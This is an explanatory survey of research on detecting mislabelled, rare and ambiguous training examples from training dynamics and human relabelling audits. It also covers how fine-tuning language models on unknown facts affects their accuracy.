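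The main advantage of second-split forgetting is that it depends little on other causes of difficulty. Maini and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and added wrong labels to both. The network learnt many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled images, because photographs are harder than digits. It then forgot the mislabelled images much faster.
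- They merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, each made up of five subclasses with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Learning time depended strongly on the size of the subclass, but forgetting time hardly did. The researchers varied which subclasses were rare and averaged over 20 versions, so the result does not depend on some subclasses being harder to recognise.

An image that the network learns late and forgets quickly is therefore probably mislabelled, while one that it learns late and retains is more likely to be rare or complex. The measure by itself is almost useless for finding rare or complex examples.

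It can also fail to distinguish a misleading picture from a wrong label. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, the first images it forgot included horses against the sky and airplanes on green backgrounds. Their labels were correct, but the network had evidently been relying on the background. Baldock and colleagues' bird against a blue sky would probably have the same problem.

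Maini and colleagues also analysed a linear model for the case where the second half of the data has no wrong labels or rare examples. They proved that after a certain amount of training on that half, the model very probably no longer predicts the wrong label but still predicts the rare example's label. If training continues forever, it predicts neither.

This result depends on the loss function. In the earlier linear model with squared loss, a wrong label in a group of 100 would stay memorised. The output for other members of the group is already 0.98 of the way to the correct target, so training on more of them would move the mislabelled example's output only from about −1 to −0.98. Maini and colleagues used an exponential loss, which keeps falling as outputs of the correct sign grow larger. The weight on the shared feature therefore keeps growing until it outweighs whatever the model used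 to memorise the wrong label.

The learning rate for the second half also matters. If it is too small, the network can learn the new images without forgetting the old ones, and if it is too large, the network may forget everything. At reasonable rates, forgetting times correlated at 0.81 between seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times.

The two measures gave different results when used to choose which training images to remove. On CIFAR-10 with planted label errors, removing the images that the network forgot fastest improved test accuracy, while removing the images it learnt last was not much better than removing random ones. With the original labels, removing the last-learnt images was worse than removing random ones, so many of them were evidently useful.

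### Choosing a cut-off

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to estimate, during training, the cut-off below which ranked images are treated as mislabelled. The ranking alone doesn't show how many of the images at the bottom are mislabelled, and for a real dataset nobody knows the number in advance.

Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives to each class before it converts them into probabilities. If *z* is an image's list of logits after epoch *t* and *y* is its assigned label:

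margin at epoch *t* = *z*_y − largest logit of any other class

area under the margin = average margin over the epochs of training

The margin is positive when the network predicts the assigned label and negative when it doesn't. Suppose a bird is labelled "dog", and for three epochs the network gives "dog" a logit of 1 and "bird" a logit of 5. In the fourth epoch it memorises the label, and the logits become 6 for "dog" and 4 for "bird". The margins are −4, −4, −4 and 2, and their average is −2.5. The last epoch's prediction alone would not show that the network had predicted "bird" in the first three. To limit memorisation, Pleiss and colleagues stop measuring before the learning rate first drops.

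They find the cut-off by planting errors of their own:

1. Add a class that doesn't exist. For CIFAR-10, this is an eleventh class.
2. Move a random eleventh of the training images into it. These are the threshold images, and all of their labels are wrong.
3. Train the network and calculate the area under the margin for every image.
4. Find the value that 99% of the threshold images fall below, and flag every other image that scores no higher than this.
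5. Repeat with different threshold images to test those used the first time.

The network can fit a threshold image only by memorising it, so these images should behave much like accidentally mislabelled ones. Together, the two shortened runs take about as much computation as one ordinary run.

The method worked well with random wrong labels. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, a network trained on all the images had a test error of 43.3%. Removing the flagged images cut this to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% for a network trained on the correctly labelled images alone. Precision and recall were 90% or more when many labels were wrong. They were lowest on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images) when few labels were wrong, which is the more common situation in practice.

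The method flagged 13% of images in the original CIFAR-100 training set, and removing them lowered test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. Pleiss and colleagues think most of the removed images were mislabelled. The fall in error is only indirect evidence of this, because removing confusing images with defensible labels could also help. In the full ImageNet training set, the method flagged 2.7% of images, and removing them made no significant difference to test error.

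### When wrong labels follow a pattern

Most of these experiments used random wrong labels. A mislabelled image of a dog was as likely to be labelled "truck" as "cat", and two similar images of dogs usually got different wrong labels. This is the easy case, because the wrong labels follow no pattern that the network could learn.

Pleiss and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which every wrong label was the class after the correct one in a fixed order. If dogs came right after birds, for example, a mislabelled bird was always labelled a dog, so the wrong labels could resemble a rule.

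A simplified calculation shows why their cut-off stops working. Assume that the network cannot tell a class's mislabelled images from its correctly labelled ones, so its probabilities match how often each label occurs in the class. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. With ten classes and 40% random errors, 60% of birds have the label "bird" and about 4.4% have each wrong label:

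margin of a mislabelled bird = ln(4.4 / 60) ≈ −2.6

If every wrong label is "dog", the margin is only ln(40 / 60), about −0.4. One bird in 11 is a threshold image, so there are six correctly labelled birds for every threshold bird. The threshold margin is therefore ln(1 / 6), about −1.8, in both cases.

| Wrong labels | Margin of a mislabelled image | Margin of a threshold image |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, random | −2.6 | −1.8 |
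| 20%, all to the next class | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| 30%, all to the next class | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| 40%, all to the next class | −0.4 | −1.8 |

When label errors are random, mislabelled images score below the threshold images, so the method flags them. When the errors follow a pattern, mislabelled images score above the threshold images. The cut-off is near the top of the threshold images' range, so a mislabelled image can score above many of them and still be flagged. This may be why recall stayed high when 20% of labels were moved to the next class but fell at 30% and 40%. At 40%, removing the flagged images lowered test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while removing exactly the mislabelled images would have lowered it to 10.8%.

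Wrong labels can also depend on the individual picture. A small, blurred dog may be more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one, and similar pictures may get the same wrong label. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, compared this input-dependent noise with random noise at the same overall rate of 40%. Their measure is the first epoch by which the network has predicted the assigned label *k* times in a row:

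first-time *k*-epoch learning = smallest *t* for which the predictions after epochs *t* − *k* + 1 to *t* all match the label

An image can count as learnt early by this measure even if the network later forgets it, so the measure differs from the epoch in which an image is learnt for good.

Yuan and colleagues ranked 45,000 training images from earliest to latest by this measure, and separately from lowest to highest loss. The table gives the share of mislabelled images at the end of each ranking. Choosing images at random would give 40%.

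| Dataset and noise | Last 5,000 learnt | 5,000 with highest loss | Last 15,000 learnt | 15,000 with highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 99.9% | 91.5% | 96.4% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, input-dependent | 99.3% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 98.9% | 84.7% | 94.6% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, input-dependent | 91.8% | 42.6% | 78.2% | 45.9% |

The very last images in the ranking were nearly always mislabelled, even with input-dependent noise on CIFAR-10. But among the last 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 3,200 had correct labels with input-dependent noise, compared with about 540 with random noise. High loss was a much poorer guide to which images were mislabelled, and on CIFAR-100 with input-dependent noise it was hardly better than chance.

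Networks probably learn input-dependent errors sooner because the mislabelled examples share features. The linear model likewise fitted wrong labels sooner when more of the examples in a group had them. When networks fit wrong labels earlier, more of the images they fit late are rare or difficult ones with correct labels.

These high shares also depend on how common the wrong labels were. As in Jiang and colleagues' test, if wrong labels had been rare, most of the images fitted late would have had correct labels.

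### Wrongly removed and wrongly kept

Yuan and colleagues used their measure to clean datasets in stages. They trained a network until it had learnt most of the images, discarded the rest, and started again from random weights on the smaller dataset. Most methods for dealing with wrong labels start with a small set of examples that are probably correct and add to it. This method starts with the whole dataset and removes a little at a time, which gives the network longer to learn difficult images with correct labels.

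They counted how many correctly labelled images the method lost as it reduced the share of wrong labels from 40% to 20%:

| Dataset and noise | Correctly labelled images before | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 27,228 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, input-dependent | 27,094 | 384 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 27,341 | 304 |
| CIFAR-100, input-dependent | 27,249 | 2,170 |

On a version of CIFAR-10 with human annotators' mistakes, the method wrongly removed 283 of the 29,896 correctly labelled images, a share between its results for random noise and for input-dependent noise. It did worst on CIFAR-100 with input-dependent noise, where it removed 8% of the correctly labelled images. Yuan and colleagues say that some of the wrongly removed images came from rare subclasses. Removing fewer images at each stage gave better results but required more training.

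The wrongly kept images are even more of a problem for the idea that late fitting reveals wrong labels. They looked more like their wrong class than their right one, such as an image that resembled a common kind of deer and had received the label "deer" by chance. On average, they came about 22,300th in the order of learning. When the researchers corrected the labels, the same images moved back to about 28,500th. The wrong labels had made them easier to fit, so searching only for late or difficult examples would not find them. This should happen more often with human mistakes than with the random noise used here, because people are more likely to choose a wrong label that suits the picture.

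### Ambiguous labels

Neither D'souza and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues planted ambiguous images, so their results don't show where these would fall, though the cleaning experiments give a hint. On CIFAR-100 with 20% random errors, removing the images flagged by the area under the margin gave a test error of 34.5%, slightly lower than the 35.5% from removing exactly the planted errors. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that their method also removed mislabelled or ambiguous images from the original dataset. If so, removing them helped accuracy, but a low margin doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a debatable one.

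Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tested ambiguous examples directly. Their aim was to make training faster by choosing the most useful examples at each step. They first train a separate model on held-out data, and then calculate:

reducible loss = current loss on the example − loss of the separate model on the example

The separate model has never trained on the example, so its loss shows how well other data can predict the label. At each step, the method draws a large batch and trains on only the tenth of it with the highest reducible loss. These imaginary figures show how it treats different kinds of example:

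| Example | Current loss | Loss of separate model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, already learnt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Typical, not yet learnt | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Mislabelled | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous between two labels | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Rare, correct label | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Choosing training examples by current loss alone would favour both mislabelled and rare examples. On CIFAR-10, this method reached 90% test accuracy with the original labels but only 28% when 10% of the labels were wrong, because the network kept training on the mislabelled examples. Choosing by reducible loss gave 91% in both cases. Random batches gave 87% with the original labels and 85% when 10% were wrong.

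Mindermann and colleagues then tried three kinds of label noise on handwritten digits:

- Uniform noise gave 10% of the digits a random label.
- Structured noise changed the labels of four easily confused digits half of the time, for example from 2 to 5.
- Ambiguous noise came from a training set of 60,000 artificial digits, each with more than one plausible label.

Choosing examples by current loss sped up training on the ordinary digits but did badly with all three kinds of noise, while choosing them by reducible loss worked with all three.

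The method works without identifying why an example is difficult. Mislabelled, ambiguous and rare examples can all have a high loss under the separate model, and the method gives all of them low priority. In a version of CIFAR-100 where 80% of the images came from 20 of the classes, it chose somewhat fewer images from the other 80 classes than random selection would have. This suited that test, because the rare classes were also rare in the test data, but it would be a poor choice where accuracy on rare cases matters. Mindermann and colleagues raise the concern that the method could give too little weight to minority groups.

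### Correct facts that a language model did not know

Researchers can test whether a language model already answers a question correctly before they train it on the answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this with simple factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, varying the example questions that preceded it. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. About 36% of the facts in their dataset met this criterion.

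They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 facts, varying the share that were unknown. The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on new questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had fitted most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had fitted all the facts.

The unknown answers were mostly correct, so wrong labels can't explain the delay. They are closer to Feldman's lone examples, because one person's birthplace can't be inferred from the birthplaces of others. But some of the questions may have been ambiguous. When the question was where Benedict is, the expected answer was Hubbard County, Minnesota. Several other American towns have the same name, and the model's answers included Louisiana and New Mexico.

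Fitting the unknown facts made the model worse at answering other questions. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned it on one kind of fact at a time and measured its accuracy on the same set of new questions:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy when stopped early | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% |
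| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model trained on unknown facts became less accurate on questions that the original model always got right, falling from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% at epoch 50. Facts of medium difficulty were the most useful for training.

In training sets that mixed known and unknown facts, removing the unknown ones made almost no difference if training stopped early. After 50 epochs, the unknown facts clearly did harm. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in an equation:

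accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts fitted / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts fitted / all training facts)

If half of the training facts are unknown, fitting all of them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with equal shares of known and unknown facts, accuracy fell by almost exactly that much, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The test measured only the harm from memorising. By design, no person, place or other item in the training questions appeared in the test questions, so knowing a new fact could not help with any of them. In practice, users might well ask about the new facts. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Feldman's argument that memorising rare, correct examples improves accuracy.

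Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" avoided most of the damage. The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, whether it trained for a short or a long time. But with early stopping it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the ordinary model.

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in three others, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They fine-tuned each one on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and also measured its accuracy on known facts that they had kept out of training. These are the results for the smallest model:

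| Training method | Unknown facts learnt | Accuracy on known facts kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | over 93% | 91% |

Fine-tuning on known facts did not cause this damage, so the new facts must have caused it. When the researchers changed only the attention layers, which pass information between words, the model learnt how to answer the questions but learnt almost none of the new facts. They also tried self-distillation, which adds a loss term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy of itself. Liu and colleagues used a similar idea to stop image classifiers from memorising wrong labels. In this experiment, self-distillation let the model memorise new facts but prevented most of the damage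 to old ones, so fitting difficult examples does not have to damage what a model already knows.

Kaplan and colleagues then used invented facts to look for the cause of the damage. Some were about places with realistic names. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew sharply with the number of invented facts. Facts about places named with random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, even when the model learnt a million of them. If the damage came from a lack of space in the model, a million facts of either kind should have caused it.

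*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learnt answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kaplan and colleagues attribute such interference to overlap between the model's internal representations of new and old facts. Overlap plays the same role in the linear model, where memorising an example can improve predictions for similar examples with the same answer and worsen them for similar examples with different answers.

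## What people find when they relabel hard examples

A training record shows that a network fitted an example late or never, but not why. Unless researchers added the label errors deliberately, the only way to find out is for people to look at the examples and judge the labels.

### Researchers inspecting their own lists

In *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2020) looked for wrong labels in the original CIFAR-100 training set. They trained a network for 75 of 200 epochs, while the learning rate was still large, and flagged the images whose loss was still as high as expected for a random label.

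"Leopard" was one of the most common labels among the flagged images. Many of these images clearly showed tigers or black panthers. The tigers are mislabelled, since CIFAR-100 has a separate tiger class. But a black panther is a leopard or jaguar with a dark coat, so "leopard" may be correct and the image merely atypical. Other flagged images contained several objects or were hard to identify, so one list included all three causes of difficulty. The paper gives the number of flagged leopards as 21 out of 50, but the class has 500 training images, so the true share is unclear.

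This kind of inspection is weak evidence. Song and colleagues knew that their method had flagged every picture they inspected, which could have made them more likely to see mistakes. They also didn't inspect a sample of unflagged images, which might have contained errors too. Swayamdipta and colleagues' blind relabelling of WinoGrande and SNLI, which included unflagged examples, was a better test.

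### How confident learning selects candidates

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so most audits start with a program that picks out suspicious labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method:

1. Split the data into parts, and get each example's class probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the examples labelled with it. This average is the threshold for the class.
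3. If an example's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, count the example as probably belonging there. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many examples of each class have each wrong label.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "leopard" and 0.6 for "tiger", because the model tends to be more confident about leopards. An image labelled "leopard" with a tiger probability of 0.65 then counts as a probable tiger, but an image labelled "tiger" with a leopard probability of 0.65 does not count as a probable leopard.

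The method assumes that all images of the same true class are equally likely to be mislabelled. It also relies on models that did not train on the example being checked, so it is closer to the C-score than to a training history. Images with low C-scores tend to be learnt slowly, so the candidates probably include many late-fitted images, but the two groups won't be identical.

### An audit of test sets

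Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning on ten image, text and audio datasets. They ranked examples by the predicted probability of the given label minus that of the most likely alternative. They then used the method to estimate how many labels were wrong, and flagged that many examples from the bottom of the ranking.

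Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged each flagged image. They could choose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers upheld the given label if at least three workers chose it. These are the results for four image datasets:

| Test set | Images flagged | Given label upheld | Suggested label better | Both apply | Neither applies | No majority |
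|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 85% | 10% | – | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 80% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 74% | 14% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 46% | 26% | 11% | 5% | 11% |

(The ImageNet images are from the validation set, because the test labels are not public.)

If we count "both apply" and "no majority" as ambiguous, about 8% of the flagged CIFAR-10 images had wrong labels, 12% were ambiguous and 80% had correct labels. For ImageNet, the figures were about 32%, 22% and 46%. Some of the correctly labelled images were very unusual, such as an airplane photographed from inside the cockpit and a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine. The researchers did not count how many were unusual, and the model may have been wrong about some ordinary pictures.

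In the IMDB dataset, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, ambiguity was more common than error among the 1,310 flagged reviews. Workers preferred the opposite label for 13% of these and reached no majority on 42%.

### Images that the program did not flag

To find out what confident learning had missed, Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review one flagged and one unflagged ImageNet image from each class, though 66 classes had no flagged image. At least two experts judged each image, spending 67 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers. The experts then settled their disagreements together.

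| ImageNet images | Given label upheld | Suggested label better | Both apply | Neither applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 58.7% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Not flagged | 84.0% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.7% |

A flagged image was about 5.5 times as likely as an unflagged one to have a better label, but only 1.4 times as likely to fit both labels. The method was therefore much better at finding wrong labels than at finding images with more than one valid label.

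The expert sample probably understates the share of flagged images that had problems, because it included one image per class regardless of how many the method had flagged. The Mechanical Turk workers rejected 42% of the given labels in this sample, compared with 54% across all flagged images.

Northcutt and colleagues confirmed label errors in 6% of the validation images, but they estimate that close to 20% have errors, because 89% of the images were not flagged. The 20% estimate includes images for which both labels are valid. If we count only those where the suggested label was better or neither label applied, the total is about 10%.

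A complete relabelling gives a similar figure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The annotators worked on groups of related classes, and could consult model predictions and expert-verified wildlife photographs. They found about 12% of the original labels to be wrong:

- 5.5% of images had one valid label, which was not the original.
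- 2.8% had several valid labels, none of which was the original.
- 3.8% contained nothing from any ImageNet class.

Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others were harder to confirm. The researchers traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah to confirm that it showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake.

A third of the images had more than one valid label. Earlier relabelling projects had put this share at 11% to 22%, including 14.9% for the labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). The newer figure is higher partly because Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, however small.

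The annotators also marked toys, drawings and other stylised versions of objects. All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested were 1 to 10 points less accurate on these images than on single-label images in general. Unusual pictures can therefore be hard even when people have checked the labels carefully.

None of the annotators was an expert on species that are hard to tell apart, and the model predictions may have influenced their choices. In an earlier case study of difficult images on which the annotators and GPT-4o disagreed, the annotators accepted or added the model's label about half the time.

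### From test images to training images

Networks don't train on validation images, so these audits can't show directly what share of late-fitted images have wrong labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), which relabelled 10,000 randomly chosen validation images, argues that systematic problems should carry over to ImageNet's training set because both sets were created in the same way. Volkov and colleagues, however, point to known differences between the two sets and make no claims about the training labels.

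Networks can learn annotators' mistakes. Volkov and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, predicted the original label for at least a third of the 4,150 images where that label was wrong but another ImageNet label was right. The model presumably learnt these mistakes from training images mislabelled in the same way, which a search for late-fitted examples could miss.

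Larger networks may be better at learning these mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on images for which the workers had preferred the suggested label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. However, the researchers used a ResNet-50 to flag the images and suggest the new labels, which favours networks that behave like it, and these may include ResNet-18.

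### Does disagreement between people predict late fitting?

To measure disagreement, researchers need many opinions on each image. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. Each of the 2,571 participants sorted 200 images into the ten classes, with an obvious image every 20 trials to check that they were paying attention. The dataset is called CIFAR-10H.

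Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned these judgments into a score for each image:

label uncertainty = 1 − share choosing the given label + largest share choosing any other label

Suppose the label is "bird", and 36 of 51 people choose "bird" while the other 15 choose "airplane". The score is 1 − 36/51 + 15/51, or about 0.59. It is 0 if everyone chooses "bird" and 2 if everyone chooses "airplane".

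Images that networks misclassified had a higher average uncertainty than random images, but the average for the best networks' errors was only about 0.17. An image would get that score if 8% or 9% of people chose the same wrong class. So people mostly agreed with the labels of the images that these networks got wrong, although a few of the images may have been very ambiguous.

Zhang and Evans also ran confident learning on the CIFAR-10 test set. More than 75% of the images it flagged had an uncertainty below 0.5, and more than 30% had an uncertainty of zero, meaning that every annotator had chosen the given label. The zero-uncertainty images are the clearest cases of images that are hard for a network but easy for people.

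Disagreement between people is therefore related to difficulty for networks, but it leaves many network failures unexplained. This is only indirect evidence about late fitting, because the networks did not train on the test images. Swayamdipta and colleagues found more direct evidence in SNLI, where disagreement was linked to the model's low confidence during training, but they studied a language model, and the link may not hold for image classifiers.

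### Human mistakes on training images

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) collected new labels for the CIFAR training sets. In CIFAR-10N, three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. About 18% of their labels differed from the official ones, and 9% still differed after a majority vote. Wei and colleagues treated the official labels as correct and counted every difference as a mistake by the workers, so the study did not audit the official labels.

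All three workers agreed with each other on 60.27% of the images, but with the official label on only 59.79%. On the remaining 0.48%, about 240 images, they unanimously chose a different label. Some of these official labels may be wrong, but workers often confused trucks with automobiles, so three of them could easily make the same mistake.

Workers can also disagree about a picture that isn't ambiguous. If every image had been equally hard, all three workers would have been right on about 56% of them by chance, which is close to the actual 60%. Some images were clearly harder than others, but much of the disagreement must have come from mistakes that could have happened on almost any image.

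CIFAR-100N contains one worker's label for each CIFAR-100 image, and 40% of these labels differ from the official ones. Some of the differing labels are not really mistakes. For example, when a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

Wei and colleagues then compared human labelling mistakes with artificial ones. The artificial labels had the same rates of confusion between classes, but the mislabelled images were chosen at random. A network trained on the CIFAR-10N majority labels reached 87.8% test accuracy, while one trained on the artificial labels reached 92.1%. They also made a harder set by using a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. The gap was wider on this set, with 77.7% accuracy for the human labels and 86.7% for the artificial ones.

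Networks also memorised the human mistakes more easily, in that they more readily gave one class a probability above 95%. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because people make mistakes on misleading pictures. A statistical test confirmed that the mistakes depended on the picture as well as its class, whereas confident learning assumes they depend only on the class. Late fitting is therefore probably a poorer guide to real labelling errors than the experiments with random labels suggest.

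### Are the same examples hard for people and models?

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, can separate a difficult question from a weak test-taker. In its simplest form:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

In one item response model, if an image has a difficulty of 1, a worker with an ability of 3 labels it correctly 88% of the time, and a worker with an ability of 0 only 27% of the time. If those two disagree, the reason may be the second worker's low ability rather than an ambiguous image. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, tested models of this kind on six crowd-labelled datasets. On most of them, the models reliably estimated ability and difficulty without using the correct labels.

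Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the same formula with language models as the test-takers. They used the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of test questions to estimate the difficulty of every question, then compared the estimates with human-based measures of difficulty. For ARC, a set of school science questions, these measures included school grade and expert ratings.

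Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, which has harder problems. Answer length correlated with model difficulty at 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that different things make questions hard for language models and for people. But a question's school grade or the length of its answer is only a rough guide to how many people would get it right. Comparing models with people's actual success rates, as CIFAR-10H allows for images, would give stronger evidence. A mistake in the answer key would also make a question look hard for models, because even the best models would be marked wrong for answering it correctly.

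### Why the share of wrong labels varies so much

When Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training set, more than 95% of the slowest-learnt images were ones whose labels had been changed. In the audit of CIFAR-10's test set, only about 8% of the flagged images had clearly wrong labels. The methods and images were different, but there would probably be a large gap even with the same method, because the original dataset has so few wrong labels.

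Imagine a training set of 50,000 images in which the network fits 80% of the mislabelled images late, but only 8% of the correctly labelled ones. A mislabelled image is then ten times as likely to be fitted late. The table shows how the share of wrong labels among the late-fitted images changes with the overall error rate:

| Wrong labels in the whole dataset | Mislabelled and fitted late | Correctly labelled and fitted late | Share of late-fitted images with wrong labels |
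|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 3,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 400 | 3,960 | 9% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 3,800 | 34% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 3,600 | 53% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 3,200 | 71% |
| 40% | 16,000 | 2,400 | 87% |

If 0.5% of labels were wrong, similar to the rate the audit confirmed for CIFAR-10's test set, deleting every late-fitted image would remove about 20 correctly labelled images for each mislabelled one. If 40% were wrong, which is common in experiments with artificial noise, it would remove almost seven mislabelled images for each correctly labelled one.

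The 80% and 8% would also vary between real datasets. Networks fit wrong labels sooner when similar images have the same wrong label, as often happens with human labelling errors. If networks fitted only 40% of the mislabelled images late, the share of wrong labels among late-fitted images would fall from 34% to 21% in the dataset with 5% errors. To estimate the share for a real dataset, researchers would need to relabel a random sample of its late-fitted images and, for comparison, a random sample of the rest.
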